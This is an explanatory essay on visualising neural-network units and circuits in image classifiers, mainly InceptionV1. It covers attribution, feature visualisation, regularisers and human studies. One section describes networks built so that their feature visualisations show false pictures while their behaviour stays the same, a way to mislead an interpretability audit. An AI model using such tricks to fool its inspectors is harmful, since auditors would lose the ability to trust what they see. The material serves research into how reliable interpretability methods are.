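# Visualising how a network's neurons combine from one layer to the next to produce a classification

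## What the pictures are meant to show, and the parts of a network they use

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "Labrador retriever". Most image classifiers since the early 2010s have been neural networks, which are made up of layers. The first layer turns the pixels into a set of numbers, the next turns those into another set, and so on up to the last layer, which produces one score for each label. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for the steps in between by adjusting millions of numbers inside the network until most of the labels are correct. Training doesn't produce an explanation of why they are correct.

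Visualisation is one way of recovering that account. Suppose a classifier returns "car" for a photograph, and someone wants to know which parts of the network led to the answer and how the network built each of them from simpler parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a partial answer for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It describes a neuron, somewhat past the middle of the network, that responds to cars. The neuron combines detectors from earlier layers, for wheels in the lower part of the image patch it covers and for windows in the upper part. A drawing of this needs pictures for the car neuron and for the wheel and window detectors, and some mark for the links between them. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that the pictures and links mean what they appear to mean.

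### One layer, worked by hand

A neuron, or *unit*, outputs a number for a given image. That number is its *activation*, and a larger one means a stronger response. Each link from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next carries a *weight*, a number that training sets and that stays the same afterwards. The later unit multiplies each earlier activation by the weight on its link, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the *bias*. It then applies a function called *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number alone. For a whole layer at once:

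$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the activations of the earlier layer, $h$ lists those of the later layer, $b$ lists the biases, and $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each later unit and one column for each earlier unit. An earlier unit is a *parent* of the later units it feeds, which are its *children*.

Suppose a child that responds to cars has two parents, a wheel detector with a weight of 0.5 and a window detector with a weight of 0.4, and a bias of −1.5 (the numbers are invented). On a photograph of a car, the wheel detector outputs 2 and the window detector outputs 3, so the child's activation is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.7. On a photograph of a bicycle, with the same wheel activation and no windows, the sum is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. A house with the same window activation and no wheels gives −0.3, which also becomes 0. At these strengths, the child behaves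 like a logical AND. With a bias of −0.5, either parent could activate the child alone, which is closer to an OR. The weights are the same in both cases, so a diagram that shows the weights but not the bias doesn't distinguish them.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a slightly larger case, with three parents, three children and no biases. The parents' activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One child has weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which give it an activation of 0.666. Another has only negative weights (−3.33, −4.50 and −0.92), so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is 0. ReLU turns every negative sum into 0, so the activation alone does not distinguish strong inhibition from a sum just below zero.

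The last layer usually has no ReLU. Its outputs are *logits*, the raw scores of the classes. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 4 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus" give "car" a probability of 84%. If the truck logit falls to 0, the probability of "car" rises to 94%, even though the car logit and its inputs have not changed. It is therefore better to trace parents and children up to a class's logit than to its probability.

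### The grid between two convolutional units

A wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a *convolution* slides one small window of weights over the whole earlier layer and computes the same kind of weighted sum at each position. Each detector therefore produces a map, called a *channel*, with one activation per position. In a convolutional network, a unit usually means the whole channel, though Feucht and Bau note that some researchers reserve "neuron" for a single position within it.

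The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions, which Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, list as relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Written out for child $c$ at position $(p, q)$, the layer formula becomes

$$h_c(p,q) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} W_{i,j,k,c}\; a_k(p+i,\,q+j)\Big)$$

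where $a_k(p+i, q+j)$ is the activation of parent $k$ at a small offset from the child's own position. Pick one parent and one child, and only the two position dimensions remain. A 5 × 5 convolution thus joins each parent to each child through a grid of 25 numbers, which anyone can draw as 25 coloured squares. A positive number in the bottom row means that the parent excites the child when the parent fires a little lower in the image, and a negative number there means that it inhibits the child. For the car unit in InceptionV1, one would expect the grid from a wheel detector to be positive towards the bottom and the grid from a window detector to be positive towards the top.

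### Weights, activations and attributions

Neural network diagrams that look similar can show different quantities. Weights are the same for every image and show what goes into a unit. Activations show what the network detected in a particular image, and where. An *attribution* is a score for how much one unit contributed to another unit, or to a class, on a given image.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures the activations of a layer as a cube, with two sides for position in the image and the third for the channels. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a slice of the cube shows that a floppy-ear detector fired, and at which spot. Whether the ear made any difference to the label is a matter for attribution, and here the method involves a choice. The article multiplies a unit's activation by a *gradient*, the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises:

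$$\text{attribution} = a \times \frac{\partial h}{\partial a}$$

The paper treats this as a convenient approximation. It finds no attribution method clearly right and suspects that all existing ones are somewhat wrong.

Weight and attribution rank the parents of the invented car unit differently. While the unit's sum is above zero, its gradient with respect to each parent equals that parent's weight. On the car photograph, the wheel detector therefore has an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and the window detector one of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The wheel detector has the larger weight, but the window detector contributed more because its activation was higher. A diagram that ranks parents by weight would correctly put wheels first, and one that ranks them by attribution would correctly put windows first.

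*Ablation* checks such scores by replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value, often zero, and measuring what changes. Setting the wheel detector to zero lowers the car unit from 0.7 to 0. This fall of 0.7 is smaller than the attribution of 1.0 because the unit cannot go below zero. On the photograph of the house, the car unit's sum is negative, so its gradient is 0 and the window detector gets no attribution, although it raised the sum by 1.2. This is a simple case of saturation, in which a small change in the input hardly changes the output. Feucht and Bau describe an ablation experiment on a version of VGG-16, a convolutional network, that classifies scenes. Removing a single unit that responded to snow lowered the accuracy for "ski resort" by 9 to 10%.

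Each set of activations describes a single input, which *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares to inspecting one tree when one wants a map of the forest. Attributions on a single image have the same limit. Weights cover every possible input, but this includes combinations that never occur. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found a clear example in a one-layer network that predicts the next fragment of a text. Of all the direct weights from "IN" to possible next fragments, the largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. A drawing of the strongest connection from "IN" would therefore show a real weight but mislead readers about what the network usefully does.

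### Why the first layer is easy and the rest are not

The weights of one layer, the first, can be viewed directly as images. AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, has 96 units in its first layer, each with an 11 × 11 grid of weights for each of three input channels. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, point out that these channels are the red, green and blue of the photograph. A unit's three grids can therefore be combined into a small colour image, large enough to show a recognisable pattern.

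The same method fails on the second layer. Its input channels are the 96 units of the first layer, which have no colours and are too many to show on a screen at once. One can still draw the grid from, say, channel 57 to channel 12, but the drawing shows only that something excites something else when it lies a little to the left. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a weight to a line in a computer program such as y = x + 5, which is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Anyone who has the model can print every weight, activation and gradient, and Voss and colleagues remark that neuroscientists might greatly value such access. They think three obstacles may explain why researchers nonetheless seldom look at weights beyond the first layer.

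A hidden weight can be interpreted only when the units at both ends have a meaning. The usual remedy is to label each unit with a feature visualisation, an image that an optimisation procedure adjusts until the unit responds strongly. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that these images can be hard to interpret themselves, in which case the units still need explaining. The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on how far the images can be trusted and whether hidden units have describable meanings at all. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believe that hidden units typically do have such meanings, but they acknowledge that many researchers are deeply sceptical.

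Even on the optimistic view, some units are hard to label. A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated things; one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If one unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues attribute such units to *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. InceptionV1 does this with the feature its car unit detects, spreading it in the next layer over a number of units that seem mainly to detect dogs. In such cases a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of a layer's units treated as a single detector, may make a better node for the diagram than a unit does. If $u$ lists the share of each parent unit in one direction and $v$ the share of each child unit in another,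 the weight between the two directions is $v^{T}Wu$.

Interactions that pass through several layers are also hard to show, because no single table of weights contains them. Suppose a tyre-texture unit feeds the wheel detector with a weight of 0.6, and the wheel detector feeds the car unit with a weight of 0.5. Each extra point of tyre texture then adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the car unit, but only while the sums at the wheel detector and the car unit both stay above zero, which depends on the image. Voss and colleagues often use such products of successive weights, called *expanded weights*, but warn that they can mislead where the non-linear steps matter.

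The remaining obstacle is the number of connections to show. Between two layers of 256 channels each, a 5 × 5 convolution has 65,536 parent-child grids and about 1.6 million weights. The traditional diagram draws units as circles and weights as lines, with colour or thickness for sign and size. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, report that it works well for small networks but poorly for large ones, where crossing lines can produce what they call a "hairball". Voss and colleagues generally draw only the largest weights into a unit. This omits many small weights, and they do not know how much of the explanation lies in those.

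## Making a picture of each unit and checking that it can be trusted

There are two common ways to get the picture that labels a hidden unit. A program can construct an image that makes the unit respond strongly, called a feature visualisation, or it can search a collection of photographs for those that already do. None of the three main experiments with people has found constructed images more useful than photographs, although they seem more precise because they aren't limited to what is in the collection. There are also theoretical reasons to be careful with both.

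### Constructing an image by following the gradient

Feature visualisation keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random pixels, computes how fast the unit's activation $h$ rises as each pixel gets brighter, moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\eta$ is the step size. For a convolutional unit, $h$ is usually the average activation over the whole channel. For a class, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends using the logit as $h$ rather than the probability.

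Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced this method, which they called activation maximisation, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Their networks were small, and their images were 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset (the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values), because otherwise the optimisation could raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. They also maximised the unit's weighted sum rather than its output. This matters for a ReLU unit because a random starting image may leave the sum below zero, where the output's gradient is zero.

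In the first layer, the image that maximises a unit's sum is known in advance. The sum is $w \cdot x$ plus a bias, so among all images with norm $\rho$ it is largest for $\rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$. For example, if a unit has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, the image of norm 10 that maximises its sum is (6, 8). The picture is therefore a scaled copy of the weights, and activation maximisation extends these first-layer images to layers where the weights can't be viewed directly.

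Deeper units have no such formula, and the optimisation could produce a different pattern on every run. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most of them led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network and found that it mostly activated that unit and not its neighbours. But on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer led to a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked so well on digits and tiny patches because those data are simple.

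They compared activation maximisation with the alternatives of the time. One of their networks could generate images, so they fixed a unit at 1 and sampled images from the network. These looked like whole digits, whereas the optimised images looked more like parts of digits, which they thought might be closer to what a single unit does. A weighted sum of earlier filters tended to recover only parts of the same features. They had no objective measure for comparing the methods, and judged activation maximisation better by eye.

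### What the regularisers add

The plain procedure doesn't work on large networks that classify photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the result as a kind of optical illusion for the network, an image full of fine, meaningless texture that the unit responds to strongly. They don't fully understand why this texture forms, but they think an important part of the cause is that operations which skip or merge positions between layers create such patterns in the gradient. The remedy is a *regulariser*, a rule that favours some images over others regardless of the unit, so every regulariser puts something into the picture that did not come from the unit.

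The simplest kind is a penalty. Instead of $h(x)$, the procedure maximises

$$h(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ is large for undesirable images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $R$ is *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a sharply textured image gives an activation of 10 and has a penalty score of 6, while a smooth one gives 8 and has a score of 1 (again, invented numbers). With $\lambda = 0.2$, the textured image wins by 8.8 to 7.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the smooth one wins by 7 to 4. The unit is the same in both cases. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the point exact: the penalty is equivalent to assuming, before looking at the unit, that the probability of an image is proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. Smooth areas in the picture are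 then no evidence that the unit prefers smooth things, and a unit that detects fine mesh may get a picture with the mesh partly smoothed away.

Another kind of regulariser moves the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after the movement can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding. This removes much of the fragile texture. However, one can't infer from the picture that the unit tolerates a small shift or tilt, because the procedure selects for patterns that still work when moved.

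The choice of image basis has a subtler effect. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine grain, and the optimisation can adjust these waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that they are roughly uncorrelated and equally strong across natural images. The objective stays the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, and the images look better and develop faster. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the new basis only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends, though it still seemed to reduce fine texture when every other regulariser was switched off. MACO, a later method, fixes the strength of each wave to that of a typical image, so the balance between coarse and fine detail is the same for every unit. It optimises only the phases, which determine how the waves line up. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, treat MACO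 as the state of the art before their own method.

The most realistic pictures come from *learned priors*. A second network, trained to generate natural images, produces the picture, and the optimisation only chooses among its outputs. If the result is a convincing dog, the unit may respond only to the fur, and the second network may have added the nose and ears that usually go with it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say the main drawback is that it is unclear which parts of the picture to attribute to which network, and Görgün and colleagues say the same.

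The older regularisers are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines penalties on large pixel values and total variation with random transformations, and applies them to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a layer. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. Since every setting affects what the picture shows, it seems sensible to make each picture under at least two quite different regularisers and to give little weight to anything that appears under only one.

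### Photographs from the dataset, and what one best image leaves out

The other method is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and show the photographs that activate it most. This needs no optimisation, and nothing in the pictures is artificial. The same records can also be used to find photographs that activate the unit moderately or not at all.

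Erhan and colleagues had already noted that it isn't clear how many photographs to keep or how to work out what they have in common, and that often only part of each photograph causes the activation. A unit that detects dogs' eyes and one that detects dogs' faces could have nearly the same top photographs, since the eyes come with the faces. This is the main argument for optimisation, which, according to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the causes.

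The way photographs are selected also matters. High activations are rare, so many of the photographs above a given threshold are only just above it, and Zhou and colleagues show that moving the threshold slightly can change the selection considerably. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, features in early layers often respond to only a few patches in a photograph and sometimes to just one. The whole photograph is then uninformative, so the paper shows the top patches instead.

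A single constructed image cannot show what a unit is invariant to, whichever regulariser is used. A unit is *invariant* to a change if the change leaves its activation about the same, as when a dog detector responds equally to a close-up and a profile. Suppose a unit outputs whichever is larger, its match to a close-up or its match to a profile. If the best possible close-up scores 10 and the best possible profile scores 9.9, the image that maximises the unit's activation is a close-up and contains no trace of the profile.

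Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimise several images together and add a *diversity term* to the objective, which rewards the images for differing from one another. In one of their examples, the single optimised image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images with no eyes and one with upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed the new guess, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the pressure to differ can also introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes. Sometimes the images differ because the unit is polysemantic, in which case no single description will cover them.

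### Tests with people

For over a decade, no one tested whether such pictures help anyone. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were, to their knowledge, the first to test this on hidden units. They showed participants reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. The references were either photographs or images constructed by the 2017 method. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

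Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with constructed images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no references. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Participants did better with photographs even for units that the experimenters had picked because their constructed images were easy to interpret. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. Accuracy in that experiment was 64% with one strongly activating constructed image and 73% with one strongly activating photograph, and rose to 72% and 91% with the full set of eighteen references.

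Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural images, which is true of nearly everyone who draws a diagram of a classifier. A bigger limitation is that they deliberately made the task as easy as possible by choosing the two test photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. The accuracies are therefore closer to an upper bound than to what a reader would achieve in ordinary use.

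It also didn't test whether optimisation separates what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it, which is supposed to be its particular advantage. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task for that. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a unit needs the eyes and not the whole face, for example, should do well. The participants were 323 crowdworkers, divided among five kinds of reference image, and two experts, who were the paper's first authors.

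| Reference images | Accuracy of crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Constructed images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for one patch, or a mixture of photographs and constructed images | 66 to 67% |

Every kind of reference was better than none, with no significant difference among them. The experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better. Simple rules that ignore the unit came close. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, as did choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied region. Covering part of an image with a square of one fixed size is a coarse intervention, and a finer one might reveal a difference. Still, if constructed images isolated causes as well as their defenders believed, they should have shown some advantage here.

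Both experiments used InceptionV1, an old and fairly small network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the 2020 task on nine models to see whether larger models or larger training sets make units easier to interpret. There was some reason to hope larger models would help, since they might be able to represent each feature with its own unit. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

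Scale made no practical difference. With photographs, people scored around 80% on all the models, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Constructed images were less helpful than photographs for every model where the experiment compared them. They were noticeably more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 (another convolutional classifier) trained to resist adversarial perturbations than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still far ahead.

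The same study contains a result that I would weight more heavily than the comparison of models.

In a further test on two of the nine models, the reference images stayed the same, but the two test photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very extreme. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were constructed images. People had learned what the unit does at the top of its range but little about its behaviour slightly below that. A parent in a diagram also passes on moderate activations, so a label that holds only at the extreme may be wrong for much of what the parent passes on.

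### Networks altered to produce false pictures

People might do poorly because the pictures are hard to read, or because they are easy to read but wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. They built two kinds of network in which this is possible.

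One relies on the fact that feature visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Three more units then combine them, and with a large constant $k$ one can write the arrangement as

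$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \quad A = \text{ReLU}(B + C)$$

Suppose $k$ is 100, the doughnut unit $D$ is 3 and the feather unit $F$ is 5. On a photograph, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 5, so $A$ copies the feather unit. On a synthetic image, $B$ is 3 and $C$ is 0, so $A$ copies the doughnut unit. The gradient then leads the optimisation to produce a doughnut, even though $A$ responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, giving each class the picture of another class. In a further variant, they made the units display the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

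The other alteration needs no classifier, because constructed images usually drive a unit well beyond any activation that photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues added extra units to a layer of ResNet-50, with biases negative enough to keep those units at zero on natural images. Once the optimisation pushes the activation high enough, the extra units switch on and dominate the gradient. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

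They accept that such sabotage may rarely be plausible. It would matter to an outside auditor who receives a network from someone with something to hide, but most people who visualise a network don't face that risk. The alterations exploit a weakness that ordinary networks share, which is that the picture comes from a region of inputs where the unit is never tested on photographs.

### How an ordinary network processes the pictures

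Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar gap in an unaltered InceptionV1. They used the class units of the last layer because it is clear what each one should detect. If a constructed "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they ranked the units by activation for each image and measured how similar the rankings were for two images. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

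Through the first two thirds of the network, the constructed images scored about 0. In those layers, a constructed image of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a constructed image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. A difference in the middle layers is more concerning, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

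Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from the class units of one network and one visualisation method, and an image constructed for a hidden unit has fewer layers in which its processing can diverge from that of natural images. The finding is still directly relevant to a chain that runs up to a class. A diagram with a constructed cat at the top and ear and fur detectors below it suggests that the cat is made of those parts, but the constructed cat may have reached its high logit through other units. Running the constructed image through the network and looking at the activations of the ear and fur detectors would test this.

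### What the optimum can guarantee

The theoretical part of the paper examines what anyone could deduce about a unit from its feature visualisation, assuming perfect optimisation and no adversary. It models the unit as a function $f$ from images, with every pixel between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. The task is to use them to predict $f(x)$ for any other image $x$.

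Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation every time gives an error of at most half the range. The theorem is that no strategy does better in the worst case, even if one knows that $f$ is a neural network, that it came from ordinary training, that it is piecewise linear or that it never decreases. For any rule that turns the four items into predictions, some function has exactly the same visualisation but makes the rule wrong by at least half the range for some image. No rule is guaranteed even to tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

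An example with one pixel shows why. Let $f$ rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ without decreasing. It might stay near 0 until just before $x = 1$, or it might jump almost to 1 just after $x = 0$. The best image, the worst image and their activations are the same in both cases, but at $x = 0.5$ the first function is near 0 and the second is near 1.

With two pixels, the problem extends to linear functions. Both $(2x_1 + x_2)/3$ and $(x_1 + 2x_2)/3$ have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they give 2/3 and 1/3. The earlier result that the best image of a first-layer unit is its weights depends on a different constraint. Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the image, which makes the best value for each pixel proportional to its weight. If the only limit is that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, every pixel with a positive weight goes to 1, and the picture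 shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

The positive results cover only constant functions, linear functions of one input and, when the question is whether an output is nearer to the function's maximum or minimum, functions known to change slowly enough. None of these describes a hidden unit in an image classifier.

The theorem rules out certifying a label from the optimum alone, however good the optimiser, but the pictures can still contain information. The theorem measures the worst error over all possible images, including ones no camera would produce, and it covers only predictions made without photographs or weights. Trained units are evidently easier to predict on natural images than in this worst case, since Borowski's participants reached 82%.

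### One source of evidence among several

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who defend feature visualisation, wrote in 2017 that it would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" on its own, and presented it as one tool to combine with others. They used photographs to check their guesses, as with the dog fur. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree on how to use it. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other methods, including dataset samples.

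The reply is fair, but other evidence helps only if it can contradict the picture. In the occlusion experiment, a mixture of five photographs and four constructed images did no better than either kind alone. Geirhos and colleagues add that someone can manipulate a network's top photographs too. If two sets of pictures both show only the top of a unit's range, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. Weights, ablations and activations on ordinary photographs are better checks because they don't depend on the top of the range.

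Recent methods try to improve the pictures without simply maximising a unit's activation. Görgün and colleagues match the statistics of real images. They collect reference images for a unit, record the activations in several layers, and optimise a new image until each channel has a similar distribution of activations. They compare distributions by sorting the values and matching them in order. Suppose a channel has activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 at three positions in the new image, and the reference values are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The procedure lowers the 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the other two unchanged. This removes the repeated motifs that plain maximisation tends to produce, because a second copy of a motif adds a high value that the reference doesn't have.

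For hidden units, they also weight each activation by an attribution score, so that the grass behind a bird doesn't appear in a beak detector's picture just because it is usually there. They report clearer pictures on several architectures, including vision transformers, and support this with a user study, but acknowledge that the method still handles complex spatial arrangements poorly. They compare it with other ways of constructing images, so their results don't overturn the finding that photographs work better. The method also takes its targets from photographs, so its pictures depend on them more than ordinary feature visualisations do.

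Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a sample from a distribution:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of an image according to a diffusion model (a generator of natural images), $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. Suppose there were only two images, a common one with probability 0.9 and activation 0, and a rare one with probability 0.1 and activation 2. With $\beta = 1$, the rare image's probability rises from 10% to about 45%. The common image keeps a probability of about 55%, which would fall to zero if one kept only the image with the highest activation.

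They tested this on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people and two language models rated how clearly sets of four images shared a concept, without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people gave the new method 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a generator through text prompts. The study was small, and it did not test whether raters could use the images to predict the unit's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the diffusion model, like other learned priors, may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

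### Which pictures to show, and what to check first

For now, photographs should be the main picture of a unit. If a diagram has room for only one image per node, it should be a photograph, cropped for early layers to the region that activates the unit. If there is more room, as in a panel that opens when the reader selects a node, it is worth showing about nine strongly activating photographs and some that activate the unit least, since both additions tended to help Borowski's participants. A few from the middle of the range, with their activations printed beside them, would show where the label stops fitting the images. Several constructed images, with the regulariser stated, should appear next to the photographs to suggest which part of them matters.

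The first check is whether a unit's label, written from the photographs that activate it most, also predicts its response to less extreme ones. Someone who hasn't seen the activations looks at pairs of new photographs, one from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and one from the low end, and uses the label to choose the one that activates the unit more. If they do little better than chance, the node should stay unlabelled, however striking its picture. Testing a whole network this way is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues put the cost of their own test at about 25,000 dollars for the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1. For a diagram of one class, only the units in the diagram need testing.

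If constructed images are also included, each can be checked by running it through the network and comparing its activation with the highest that any photograph reaches, and the parents it activates with those that the photographs activate. A constructed image that activates different parents may still be worth keeping as a curiosity, but it shouldn't be shown at the end of links it doesn't use.

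## Reading the weights between two neighbouring layers

The weights between two neighbouring layers can be interpreted once the units in both layers have reliable labels. *Visualizing Weights* starts with a child unit and finds the parents with the largest weights to it, positive or negative. It shows a picture of each parent beside the grid of weights that joins that parent to the child, with excitation in one colour and inhibition in another. The article labels its units with constructed images, but photographs are the safer choice because Borowski's participants did much better with them.

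Ranking the parents requires one number for each, but a convolutional link is a grid of weights. One ranking in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) averages the absolute values of the weights in each grid. Ranking by the largest weight can give a different order. For example, a parent with one weight of 0.9 and 24 zeros ranks above a parent with 25 weights of 0.1 by largest weight, but below it by average (0.036 against 0.1). A diagram should therefore state which measure it uses.

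### Position, and why the grids go side by side

Some units in InceptionV1 respond to a person next to an animal and come in mirrored pairs. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights into one such pair as grids. For the unit that responds to a person on the left, the grids from human detectors are positive on the left and negative on the right. The grids from the other input units, mainly dog detectors, are the reverse. For the other unit of the pair, left and right are swapped in every grid.

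Each cell of a grid stands for an offset from the child's position, not a place in the photograph. In a deep layer, one step in the grid covers many pixels, and the parent responds to a patch wider than one step. A coloured cell therefore shows roughly where a part should be but shows little of its outline.

A single grid is easy to misread. On its own, the grid from a human detector would fit a unit that detects people slightly to the left. Seeing the dog detector's grid beside it suggests what the unit is for. The comparison only works if all the grids share one colour scale. If each has its own, a weight of 0.01 in one grid can look as strong as a weight of 0.5 in another.

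Many of the grids that researchers have drawn for InceptionV1 are not stored in the network in that form. Between the parents and a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 convolution there is often a *bottleneck*, a 1 × 1 convolution that squeezes the parents into a smaller number of channels. If $U_{k,m}$ is the weight from parent $k$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and $V_{i,j,m,c}$ is the weight from that channel to child $c$ at offset $(i,j)$, the grid in the diagram is

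$$W_{i,j,k,c} = \sum_m U_{k,m}\,V_{i,j,m,c}$$

These are expanded weights, which ignore the ReLU at the bottleneck. Suppose a parent feeds two bottleneck channels with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and these feed the child with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some offset. The diagram shows 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. On an image where the second channel stays at zero as the parent's activation changes, the effective weight is 0.30. *Visualizing Weights* uses expanded weights despite this error because bottleneck channels compress so much information that they are often polysemantic, and a diagram that stopped at them would have nodes that nobody could label.

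### Curves from shorter curves

Layer mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, has ten units that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. Their main inputs come from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues draw the 5 × 5 grid of weights from one of these simpler curve detectors to a mixed3b unit of the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc shaped like the curve that the mixed3b unit detects, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. The unit's sum therefore goes up when the simpler detector responds to a piece of curve with the right orientation anywhere along that arc.

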